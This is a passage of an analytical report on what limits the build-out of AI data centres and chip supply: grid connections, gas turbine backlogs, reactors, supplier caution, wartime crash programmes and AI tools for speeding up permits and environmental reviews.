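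Operators also need the legal authority to cut a site's supply. PJM proposed to curtail large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Other regions are trying voluntary terms. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, is developing a service that large users can get sooner if they accept interruptions.

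Texas has the most detailed version. A Batch Zero developer can use some grid capacity before all the upgrades are complete if it lets ERCOT automatically reduce the site's consumption whenever nearby lines are overloaded. Because these reductions depend on the state of local lines, they address the transmission limits that the Duke study left out. A separate option lets developers who plan their own generation count it against the transmission capacity they need.

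## Building power plants and on-site generation

A developer who can't get enough power from the grid in time can build a power plant at the data centre. This avoids most of the wait for a grid connection, but the developer has to obtain equipment, fuel and permits.

### How much power AI may need

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest runs at the time drew a little over 0.1 gigawatts. Computation in these runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Power grows more slowly because chips become more efficient and developers spread the work over longer runs. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and duration 1.15-fold, power grows by 4.5/(1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold. The forecast uses annual growth rates from 2.2-fold,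 the historical trend, to 2.9-fold.

This forecast covers demand and does not examine in detail whether anyone could supply the power. It notes that developers who can't lengthen their training runs might slow the growth of computation instead of building larger sites. A developer can also split a run between sites, as Google DeepMind has done, so no single place has to supply 16 gigawatts.

Epoch AI considered more than 100 gigawatts worldwide and 50 in the US plausible for all AI data centres by 2030. That estimate already looks low if Patel is right that the US is adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Patel counts only the power that servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add 20% to 30%, and a reliable system needs about 20% more generating capacity than it normally uses. A gigawatt of servers therefore needs about 1.5 gigawatts of power plants, so the 20 gigawatts added in the US in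 2026 would need about 30.

### How the sources compare

The table's lead times for large gas turbines come from Utility Dive's coverage of Siemens Energy and from S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Most of the other rows are based on individual projects, some still only planned, so they are a better guide to what is possible than to what is typical.

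| Source of power | Size of one unit | Lead time | What mainly sets the time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 300–600 MW | 3–5 years for the turbine | Maker's order book | Utility Dive, S&P Global |
| Small turbine or piston engine | 2–60 MW | 1–3 years | Maker's order book, air permit | Crusoe's order from Boom: placed in 2025, first deliveries planned for 2027 |
| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW, installed in large groups | From 3 months | Factory output | Bloom Energy's 2025 promise to Oracle |
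| Solar with batteries | Any size | 1–3 years | Land, permits, installation | Rough range for large American projects |
| Reactor restart | 600–840 MW | 3–4 years | Repairs, inspections, hiring | Crane, Pennsylvania: deal in 2024, restart planned for 2027 |
| New large reactor | 1,000–1,600 MW | 5–6 years of construction in China, 17 years in all at Vogtle | Construction, then licensing | Zhangzhou 1 and Vogtle 3 |
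| Small modular reactor | 50–350 MW | About 8 years | Licensing and building a new design | Darlington, Ontario: application in 2022, start planned for 2030 |

### What limits the makers of gas turbines

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins rows of blades. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then makes steam for a second turbine, so the plant converts about 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. These plants are the cheapest to run, but they need large turbines that few companies can make.

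The turbine blades nearest the flame work in gas hotter than their melting point. Foundries cast them from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, with narrow channels inside for cooling air. Few foundries can make them, and jet engine makers compete for the same castings. According to Patel's interviewer, Elon Musk has found that the wait for one blade he wanted extends beyond 2030. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that Siemens Energy was expanding a plant that makes blades and vanes. New foundries and assembly lines also need machinists, welders and inspectors, who take years to train.

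Turbine makers could have started expanding earlier, but they spent much of the past decade with too much capacity. GE alone announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in 2017. They also have reason to worry about their new customers. Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* points out that technology companies fund AI developers, who in turn commit to buying those companies' chips and cloud services. If AI growth stops, turbine orders could fall too.

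The makers don't seem to be short of money. GE Vernova, the successor to GE's power business, held $13.1 billion in cash in mid-2026, even after returning more to shareholders in six months than in all of 2025. Siemens Energy raised its share buybacks for the year by up to €1 billion.

GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Of this, 53 gigawatts were firm orders and 63 were reserved production slots. The total was 62 gigawatts nine months earlier, and the company expects at least 130 by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

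GE Vernova planned to produce gas turbines at a rate of 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At those rates it would finish its 116-gigawatt backlog in early 2031. This is consistent with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reports that the company is taking reservations for 2031. But it shipped only 3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, and 20 a year requires 5 a quarter. Most of the planned increase comes from new machine tools in existing factories. The company had installed about 325 of these tools by mid-2026 and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year.

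Power Magazine reports that Siemens Energy had 95 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract by August 2026, of which 69 were firm. The company expects to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts this year. In June it said it was sold out until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). It plans to raise its capacity for large turbines from about 35 a year to more than 50 by fiscal 2028, and to double its capacity for medium-sized turbines from the 2025 level to about 100 a year.

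Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had orders for 80 large turbines totalling 35 gigawatts, up from 23 gigawatts a year earlier. It expects to deliver the latest orders between 2028 and 2030, according to Utility Dive. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Mitsubishi would double its turbine production capacity within two years. Reuters' *MHI To Double Gas Turbine Production Capacity By FY2030* (2026), citing a Japanese newspaper, gives fiscal 2030 instead, so either the plan slipped or the first report was too optimistic.

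A developer can obtain permits, lay a pipeline and prepare the site while waiting for a turbine. If a turbine ordered today is due in 2030, its delivery determines when the plant can be finished, so a faster permit would probably save no time.

### Smaller machines, fuel cells and solar

Smaller turbines are less fuel-efficient but can arrive sooner. Some are aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive generators. In December 2025, Boom Supersonic, which was developing an airliner, sold 29 of these, with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, to the data centre builder Crusoe, though it had not yet delivered any to a customer.

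Piston engines are easier to make than turbines, and more companies make them. Patel thinks truck engine manufacturers could switch spare capacity to generators as car production falls. Ship engines also work, and the cloud company Nebius is using them at a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity chemically instead of burning it, so they emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that make air permits difficult. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, promised in 2025 to power an Oracle data centre within 90 days. At the time it planned to double its factory output to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. Bloom can't yet supply ten large sites a year, though it can supply one very quickly.

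Solar power needs no fuel, but a data centre that runs day and night needs panels with several times the capacity it draws. In a sunny region, a gigawatt of panels produces about 6 gigawatt-hours a day, while a data centre drawing a gigawatt uses 24. It would need at least 4 gigawatts of panels, covering nearly 100 square kilometres, and about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the hours without sun. To get through cloudy weeks, it would need even more of both, or gas engines as a backup. Panels and batteries are mass-produced, so finding land and getting permission to use it may take longer than getting the equipment.

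### Licensing and building reactors

Restarting a closed reactor is the quickest way to get more nuclear power, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The three American candidates are Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa, which together would supply about 2.2 gigawatts. Microsoft has agreed to buy Crane's output, and Google most of Duane Arnold's. In July 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cleared Palisades to return to operating status, but the owner had more work to do and missed its target of restarting that year.

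The Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia took about 17 years from its site permit application to commercial operation, and even instant licensing would have removed only about a third of that time. Its owner applied for the permit in August 2006 and received the full licence in February 2012, five and a half years later. Builders poured the reactor's first concrete in March 2013, and commercial operation began in July 2023, about seven years behind the original schedule.

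Licensing and construction partly overlapped. In 2012, NRC inspectors found that steel bars in the foundation did not match the approved design, and the owner had to get the licence amended before pouring the concrete. But the largest delays came during construction. The builders had started before the detailed design was complete, factory-made sections arrived late or needed repair, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

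China built the same design as Vogtle's at Sanmen, where the first unit took more than nine years from first concrete to commercial operation. That suggests Vogtle was slow partly because the design was new, not only because American builders were out of practice. Zhangzhou 1, which uses a Chinese design its owner had already built elsewhere, took five years and two months and opened in January 2025. Zhangzhou 2 took five years and four months.

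The Chinese regulator issued Zhangzhou's construction licence only a week before builders poured the first concrete, but choosing and preparing the site had already taken years. Even at Zhangzhou's speed, a reactor started in early 2027 would not open until 2032. New large reactors can't supply power for training runs in 2030 unless construction has already begun.

Small modular reactors are supposed to take less time because factories make more of the plant. The project at Darlington, Ontario, has a realistic schedule. Its owner applied for a construction licence in October 2022, received it in April 2025, and plans to start the first 300-megawatt unit in 2030. Construction would therefore take about as long as at Zhangzhou, but the unit would produce only a quarter of the power.

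Later reactors of the same design may be quicker to build, but Vogtle 4 took as long as Vogtle 3. Licensing has become faster in some cases. TerraPower applied for a construction permit for its Wyoming reactor in March 2024, and the NRC finished the safety review in December 2025. Speeding up licensing further, with AI or otherwise, would still leave years of construction.

### Why AI companies can pay for faster power

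Patel thinks the industry will solve its power problem because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and Patel estimates that doubling the power price would raise this to about $1.50. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 10 cents an hour, so doubling the price would add another 10 cents, or about 7% of the total cost.

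The plant would also be cheap to build compared with the price of the chips, even if turbine prices rise. Patel's interviewer put a combined-cycle plant at $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks buyers could afford up to $3,500 for something faster. For 1.4 kilowatts, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $2,800, or about 6 cents an hour over five years of continuous use, before interest and spare equipment. The $1,500 figure may be out of date, since GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

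Some AI labs have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s. At that rent, the chips' owner could pay nearly 80 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, about 11 times the price above, and still break even.

Delay costs much more than expensive power. A gigawatt of compute rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Paying an extra $2,000 per kilowatt for the 1.5 gigawatts of generating capacity that supplies it costs $3 billion, so equipment that can be running sooner pays for itself if it brings the chips online three or four months earlier. Turbine buyers already favour speed. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said in June that speed was "currently more critical than efficiency" and that data centre customers would pay more for it.

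Patel expects about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to use on-site generation. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment and counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. Patel also thinks batteries and rarely used power plants could free about 200 gigawatts on the American grid by covering the hours of highest demand. That is well above the 76 to 126 gigawatts in the Duke study of flexible demand. Batteries could make up the difference, but Patel concedes the regulation would be difficult.

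Patel is more worried about labour, which he calls a huge constraint. The 1.2-gigawatt site at Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At the same ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, about half of his interviewer's estimate of the number of electricians in the US. Patel expects wages to rise sharply, and factories in Asia to ship larger sections of data centres with the wiring and cooling already installed.

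### Fuel, permits and reliability

Small turbines use roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day per gigawatt, so 100 gigawatts would need about 20 billion cubic feet a day, nearly a fifth of American production. Drillers could probably supply much of that over several years, but the gas also has to reach the site, and new pipelines can be delayed. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs 303 miles from West Virginia to Virginia, received federal approval in 2017 and opened in 2024, about six years late. A developer can avoid most of this risk by building next to a gas field or an existing pipeline with spare capacity, but the number of such sites is limited.

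Gas equipment also needs an air permit, and a company may be tempted to start without one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned an idle appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre within about four months in 2024. The local utility couldn't supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. None had an air permit. The county health department held that portable turbines didn't need one if they stayed for less than a year.

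The law center, which represented the civil rights organisation NAACP, argued that this exemption did not cover turbines and that federal law required a permit before they ran. Nearby residents objected to the turbines' nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, in an area that already had poor air. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines totalling 247 megawatts. In January 2026 the EPA rejected the idea that being portable or temporary exempts turbines from permits.

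The dispute doesn't seem to have delayed xAI much, because the turbines ran throughout. The company has since built a gas plant across the state line in Mississippi, where it has met similar opposition. According to headlines on ServerNews, in autumn 2026 it faced a possible $6.1 million fine over data centre construction in Mississippi and another legal case over gas turbines. A gigawatt of compute earns that much rent in about five hours, so fines of this size won't deter anyone, but a court order to switch off the turbines would. Opponents elsewhere may also go to court before construction starts, and permits would then cause real delays. Patel thinks developers can avoid much of this in rural Texas, and that the Trump administration has made air permits easier to get.

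A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. Suppose a data centre needs a gigawatt from 50-megawatt turbines that fail independently and are each available 95% of the time. With 20 turbines, all of them would be available only 36% of the time. With 24, at least 20 would be available 99.4% of the time, and with 26, about 99.98%. To reach that last level, the owner has to buy about 30% more turbines than the site uses. With 500-megawatt units, a single spare would add 50%, which is one reason large turbines suit isolated sites poorly. A problem with the gas supply could still stop all the generators at once, so the site also needs stored fuel or some connection to the grid.

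### Whether there is enough quick equipment

AI companies can pay more than other buyers for turbines, but factories still have to make them. GE Vernova sold 61 aeroderivative turbines and 52 heavy-duty ones in the second quarter of 2026. By August, lead times were lengthening at GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Baker Hughes, which makes smaller turbines, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Some of the hundreds of gigawatts on order may be duplicates. New suppliers help a little. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of American gas turbine orders, according to a ServerNews headline.

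Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines annually in the coming years. It attributes 70 to 80 gigawatts to ordinary demand, which leaves about 40 for data centres. At 1.5 gigawatts of plant for each gigawatt of servers, that is enough for about 27 gigawatts of new servers a year. If American server additions keep growing 1.8-fold a year, the United States alone would add 65 gigawatts of servers in 2028, which would need almost 100 gigawatts of plant.

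Engines, fuel cells, solar and spare grid capacity would have to cover the remaining 60 gigawatts or so. The spare grid capacity in the Duke study could fill a gap of about that size, but only once, because new data centres would then be using it. The other sources would have to expand from a few gigawatts a year to tens of gigawatts within two years. That would be difficult, although engine and battery factories are much easier to expand than the EUV machine supply chain. Power seems likely to delay many sites between 2027 and 2029, even if it never limits total compute as much as chip production does.

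AI companies could narrow the gap by outbidding the buyers of the other 70 to 80 gigawatts of turbines. Many of those buyers want gas plants to replace coal, so if they were outbid, they would probably burn coal for longer.

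## Telling physical limits from legal, financial and organisational ones

A developer can wait four years for a gas turbine, though building one takes far less time. Most of the extra time is spent waiting behind earlier orders, and the queue is long because turbine makers expand cautiously. Other delays come from rules, poor planning or the work itself, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### Four tests

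One way to tell these causes apart is to imagine changing one thing at a time and ask whether the step would finish sooner.

| Kind of limit | Would the step finish sooner if… | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | someone paid more or took on more of the risk? | A turbine maker won't add a hall until buyers pay deposits |
| Legal | the rules were different, with the same money and people? | A fab can't break ground without an air permit |
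| Organisational | people planned or shared information better, with the same money and rules? | A transformer arrives late because nobody ordered it until the design was final |
| Physical | none of these would help | A fab must make a wafer's layers one after another |

Only a physical limit sets a time floor, the shortest time a step can take with present technology, whatever anyone spends or plans.

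A step often takes much longer than is physically necessary. Strong demand has led ASML to try to cut the assembly time for its EUV machines by more than a quarter. The United States takes longer than Taiwan to build fabs and longer than China to build reactors, so at least the extra time isn't due to physical limits.

Spending more can remove a limit for one buyer without removing it for the whole industry. A cloud company that pays to move up the queue for turbines gets its turbine sooner, but another buyer gets one later, and total compute hardly changes. Spending removes the limit for the industry only if it funds new capacity.

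### Mirrors, permits and other mixed cases

The lead time for an EUV mirror can include both a physical limit and a financial one. Workers polish the mirror by removing a little material, measuring the surface and correcting it, again and again. Suppose this takes eight months and a workshop has ten polishing machines, so it finishes 15 mirrors a year. If 30 mirrors are already waiting for a machine, a new order waits two years before its eight months of polishing. With 20 machines, output would double and the wait would fall to one year, but polishing would still take eight months. So eight of the original 32 months are a physical limit, and the other 24 are financial because the workshop could shorten them by buying more machines.

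Whether a shortage is physical or financial also depends on the period considered. ASML couldn't buy many more EUV mirrors for next year at any price, but it probably could for 2030. The machines that polish the mirrors take time to build, and the people who run them may take longer to train. Patel guesses that Carl Zeiss, which supplies the mirrors, has fewer than a thousand people working on EUV optics, all of them very specialised.

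When a permit requires field data, the delay can be partly physical and partly legal. In the United States, a company that wants to build a large new source of air pollution, such as a big gas plant, may have to submit a year of air measurements. Spending more can't speed this up, but the regulator can sometimes accept four months of data or records from an existing station nearby, and the company can start measuring while it is still negotiating for the land. The wait is therefore mostly legal and organisational, although each season's air can only be measured in that season. Starting early adds little expense and needs no change in the law, while a rule that required less data might cause the regulator to miss the season with the worst smog.

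### Why a supplier may wait even when expansion looks profitable

A hall built for EUV optics has few other uses, so its owner can't recover the money if demand disappears. Economists call such an investment irreversible, and delaying one can be the better choice even when it should make a profit on average.

Suppose a hall costs $100 million, and in a year its owner will know whether the AI boom is going to last. If it lasts, the hall will earn $180 million over its life. If it ends, the hall will earn $40 million. With even odds, building now earns $110 million on average, a profit of $10 million. An owner who waits builds only if the boom lasts, and loses the first year's earnings, say $20 million. That leaves a profit of $60 million half the time, or $30 million on average, so waiting is better. In general, if p is the chance that the boom lasts, L is the earnings lost by waiting and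 B is what the hall earns in a bust, then

gain from building now instead of waiting = p × L − (1 − p) × (100 − B)

The $180 million no longer appears in the formula, so a supplier who hears that the boom will be bigger than expected has no more reason to build now, unless the news also makes a lost year more expensive or a bust less likely. Bernanke (1983) derived a general version of this result in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* and called it the bad news principle.

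With these numbers, the owner should build now only if the chance that the boom lasts is above 75%. An AI company might put that chance at 90%. A memory maker that went through the slump of 2023, or a turbine maker that cut thousands of jobs in its own industry's last slump, might put it at 50%. The AI company and the manufacturer could therefore disagree about building the hall even if they agreed on how much it would earn in a boom.

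A customer can persuade the owner to build the hall at once by paying a deposit. If a bust has a 50% chance and the customer would forfeit more than $40 million by cancelling, the hall would earn more than $80 million even in a bust, so the owner does better by not waiting.

The formula also suggests why ASML might be slower to expand than a firm with rivals. Its customers can't buy EUV machines elsewhere, so many of the sales it misses this year are only delayed until next year, which makes L small.

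### ASML's order terms and the fall in AI shares

ASML has shifted some of the risk to its customers by taking down payments. Dassen, its finance chief, describes them as "enough to hurt" a customer who cancels, according to KSL.

But ASML isn't yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. It first wants to assess whether customers will be ready for the machines and whether it can deliver them. Dassen also doesn't want to sell every slot to three early customers and then have to turn away a fourth. Waiting protects late buyers, but it gives parts makers without firm orders less reason to build for 2029, and a factory that opens in 2029 probably has to be under construction by 2027. ASML itself has already started its second campus without those orders.

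Price may be another reason to hold back, because a seller who expects prices to rise has little reason to commit early. ASML expects to benefit from price increases in 2027 and 2028, and Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that ASML's managers stressed flexible pricing while demand is high.

In April, ASML said that long-term commitments from its customers' own customers supported much of the demand. Many of those commitments ultimately depend on a few AI companies, whose creditworthiness can change quickly. Patel recalls about four months in which suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply OpenAI with compute, fell sharply. After OpenAI raised $110 billion, suppliers were willing to sign again.

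Investors had similar doubts in autumn 2026. On October 15 ASML's shares fell 5% in a wider sell-off, and the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record. ASML's share price had already fallen from more than 45 times expected earnings in June to about 30. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, blamed this mainly on scepticism about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, which is about the earliest that a fab started now could produce chips. He added that the shares could fall to a little over 20 times earnings in a downturn.

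When share prices fall, AI companies find it harder to raise money for deposits, and suppliers remember earlier busts. Lead times could therefore grow even if the physical work stays the same. TSMC kept its 2026 capital spending plan at $60 billion to $64 billion on the day ASML's shares fell 5%. That is only weak evidence that the sell-off did no harm, because TSMC had probably committed most of the money by then. Its plans for 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence.

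### Intel's fabs in Ohio

Intel announced its Ohio project in 2022 and expected chips from it in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*. In February 2025 Intel moved the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031 and the second's to 2032. Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update*, said Intel wanted to match production to the needs of its business and the market, so it would build more slowly and speed up again if customers appeared.

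The site had been under construction since 2022, so the first fab will take eight or nine years, compared with an American average of about two and a half in the 2010s. By January 2025 crews had worked 6.4 million hours there and poured more than 200,000 cubic yards of concrete. By Exyte's figures, a single large fab takes 30 million to 40 million hours and 785,000 cubic yards. A crew the size of TSMC's in Arizona could have worked 6.4 million hours in about four months. Early site work needs fewer people than fitting out a cleanroom, but the gap is too large for that to explain, so most of the delay must be financial.

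Subsidies didn't remove the financial limit on Intel's Ohio fabs. Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025) reports that Intel had received $2.2 billion of the $7.8 billion it was due under the federal chip programme. The two Ohio fabs alone will cost more than $28 billion.

In July 2025, Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees in *Steps in the Right Direction* that the company had invested "too much, too soon", and that its factories were underused as a result. He slowed the Ohio project again and dropped planned projects in Germany and Poland. The German project alone was a €40 billion investment, a quarter of it from the government, according to The Stack's *New Intel CEO kills off 50 billion in global projects*. From then on, Intel would add capacity only when customers committed to buying a certain volume.

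A year later Intel was short of chips. It had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity (James 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). In July 2026 it told analysts that its main problem was supply and raised its capital spending for the year above $20 billion (Hsiao 2026, *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling*). In August it sold $20 billion of shares to pay for capacity. By October it still hadn't brought the Ohio date forward, though it aims to open another Arizona fab by the end of 2028.

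The shortage doesn't prove that Intel's caution was a mistake, because no fab it could have sped up in July 2025 would have been producing much a year later. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, reports that Tan gave three causes for the shortage in October: the yield and cycle time of one manufacturing process, an industry-wide shortage of the base material for chip packages, and an explosion that closed a fab in Israel. An extra building in Ohio would not have fixed any of these quickly. Any harm from the slowdown would begin in about 2028, when a fab built at normal speed could have opened.

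### Whether the caution is a mistake

Patel thinks chip suppliers are making a serious error by preparing for too little demand. Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they need, but Nvidia prepares for a little less, and each supplier further down the chain prepares for less again, some for only half. If each of four firms in a row prepares for 90% of what its customer asks, the last one prepares for 66% of the original need. Patel also says suppliers keep calling SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the next year too high, even after the previous ones came true.

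AI companies can also make the mistake of contracting for too little compute. Anthropic signed contracts for less than it might have used, because it could have gone bankrupt if revenue had arrived late. Revenue then grew faster than planned, and Anthropic had to turn to providers it would once have avoided. Late buyers also pay more. Some labs now pay $2.40 an hour for H100s, up from about $2 in 2024.

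Suppliers can defend their caution on the grounds that they would bear the losses from a glut, while their customers would collect most of the gains from extra capacity. Patel says ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their capabilities improved. It therefore receives little of the value that one more machine would add to a data centre. An AI boom can also hurt a supplier's other business. Intel expected its PC chip sales to fall 20% in the last quarter of 2026, mainly because AI had made memory scarce and expensive. And if a sole supplier such as Zeiss expanded too far and failed, AI companies would be worse off than they are with a cautious one.

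The suppliers' caution seems reasonable for each firm but bad for the industry as a whole. Buyers could change this by taking on more of the risk, but Anthropic's caution suggests that even buyers are less certain than some of their forecasts imply.

### Liberty ships

Crash programmes show how far lead times can fall when money is plentiful and legal limits are relaxed. Between 1941 and 1945, 18 American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one simple design. The first took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. Over roughly the same period, the labour per ship fell from more than a million hours to about half a million.

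The time needed to build each ship fell nearly sixfold, while the labour fell only about twofold. The yards achieved the rest of the time savings by putting more people on each ship at once and by building large sections before the keel was laid. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel. That count excludes the time workers had already spent preparing huge sections, so the record is a poor guide to the full lead time.

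The US government paid for new yards to build Liberty ships, bought every ship and rewarded early delivery, so the builders had little to fear from a glut. It also controlled the steel supply and could favour shipyards over civilian users. Welding replaced much of the riveting, and new workers could learn it quickly. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) found that investment in the yards explained much of the improvement that earlier economists had credited to practice.

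The planners also avoided one of the slowest parts to make. Modern ships used steam turbines, but the navy needed the few factories that could cut turbine gears, so the planners gave the Liberty ships an old-fashioned piston engine that many firms could make. Building the ships so quickly lowered their quality, and many hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two.

### xAI's first Memphis data centre

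xAI says it built its first data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days in 2024, and doubled the number of chips in another 92. Amazon's fastest data centres take about eight months.

xAI saved time by using an existing building and mobile turbines, and by not waiting for an air permit. The chips were also the product of earlier work, since TSMC had started their wafers months before. If xAI hadn't taken them, another data centre would have, so xAI got its compute much sooner but the world's total barely changed. Other companies can copy the method only while there are suitable empty buildings and spare turbines.

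### Why fabs and optics would gain less

Fab builders could use some of these methods, such as assembling pipework and cleanroom sections elsewhere, working around the clock and repeating one design. But TSMC's first Arizona fab took 22 to 24 months to go from the arrival of its first machines to volume production. Even if the building had gone up instantly, the fab would still have needed more than half of its 42 to 44 months for this stage. Better preparation could shorten the stage, as TSMC expects at its next fab, but engineers would still have to wait for wafers before each round of fixes.

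Practice would also help less than it did in the Liberty shipyards. Each yard built about 150 ships on average, doubling its experience about seven times. TSMC's five fabs in Arizona amount to just over two doublings. ASML has already made several hundred EUV machines and will double that total only once or twice by the end of 2030.

Optics would probably gain the least. A shipyard could train a welder in weeks and repair a bad weld later, but a tiny error in an EUV mirror can ruin the image. Shipyards could also use piston engines instead of turbines, but no simpler part could replace the mirror. The nearest equivalent is to print some layers with older DUV machines, which are also in short supply. With enough money, Zeiss could install more polishing machines and train more people, and it would make more mirrors after a few years, but each mirror would still take about as long to polish.

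## What AI has done for permits, licences and grid studies

Permits, licences and grid studies are largely documents and calculations, so AI should be able to speed them up sooner than mirror polishing or construction. AI has saved a lot of time in some tests on individual tasks, but it is much less clear that any power plant or fab will open earlier as a result.

### Environmental review

Most energy projects that need a federal review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) get only a brief check. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions, which agencies finish in days or weeks. Some of the rest need an environmental assessment, which the law gives agencies a year to finish. The most serious cases need a full environmental impact statement, which usually has a legal limit of two years.

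The median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, down from 3.6 in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The 4.5-year average for 2010 to 2018 is higher partly because a few very slow reviews raise it and partly because it includes the wait for the agency's decision. AI can't explain much of the improvement since 2019, because the main federal project to use it for these reviews had only about 20 testers in its first year.

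The Department of Energy started the PermitAI project in 2023 at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Agencies had kept old reviews in scattered databases, often in formats that software couldn't read. The laboratory gathered them into one collection. The second version, released in August 2025, has more than 120,000 documents from 60,000 reviews. The laboratory also built tools that search the collection, sort public comments and draft sections of new reviews.

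*PermitAI*, a slide presentation from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports savings from the lab's own tests. Users became about 50% more efficient at researching past reviews. In more than ten real cases from four agencies, sorting and summarising public comments took 94% less time on average, with results broadly similar to those of experts. The comment tool can process more than 2,500 comments an hour, but agency staff still have to answer them.

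Drafting has improved less. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, tested AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 102 drafting tasks based on published environmental impact statements. The agents received the source documents and detailed instructions. The published sections average about 1,300 words, and the agents took 8 to 14 minutes on average to draft each one. Experts scored drafts for 25 of the tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. Anthropic's agent did best, averaging 4.1, where 4 means mostly correct with minor omissions. These scores somewhat overstate the quality of a typical draft, because AI judges had already picked the best of several for the experts to read. The main weakness was accuracy, with errors such as misplaced data and wrong citations.

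According to OpenAI (2026), the 19 experts thought such agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. The saving is modest given that the agents write a draft in ten minutes, probably because someone still has to check every fact. The agents ran on 2025 models such as GPT-5, and current models would probably do better. OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks, but the test did not show this.

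Suppose drafting takes a third of a 26-month review and no other work can happen during drafting. Cutting drafting time by 15% would then shorten the review by about 1.3 months. If better models made drafting three times as fast, the review would be nearly six months shorter.

The other two thirds would include many waits that faster writing can't shorten. A survey of nesting birds has to be done in nesting season. The public needs time to read the draft and comment, and other agencies may have to consider endangered species or historic sites. Opponents can sue after the decision. Federal rules have long required agencies to wait at least 30 days between finishing a statement and making a decision, but the median gap has been 2.8 months. Agencies also pause reviews, for example when a developer changes the plan. The council's figures include these pauses, so they can't show how much of the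 26 months was spent working.

AI may save more time by helping agencies reuse earlier studies than by writing new text. Zapatka and Landau found that reviews that build on an earlier, broader study are typically faster than full impact statements, though their figures exclude the time spent on the earlier study. Broad studies and the reviews that build on them made up only about 12% of the longer reviews for low-carbon energy and power lines. A searchable collection of past studies could help agencies find more that they can reuse.

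Environmental review under NEPA doesn't delay most data centres, because a company that builds on private land without federal money usually doesn't need one. It matters more for long power lines such as SunZia, where construction started 15 years after the application. For fabs and gas plants, the wait is more often for an air permit.

### Nuclear licensing

A reactor developer has to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) detailed engineering and safety reports. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced that they would use AI to compile these reports. According to Cyprus Mail (2025), the system draws on past successful applications and pulls data from engineering studies into a draft, which people then refine.

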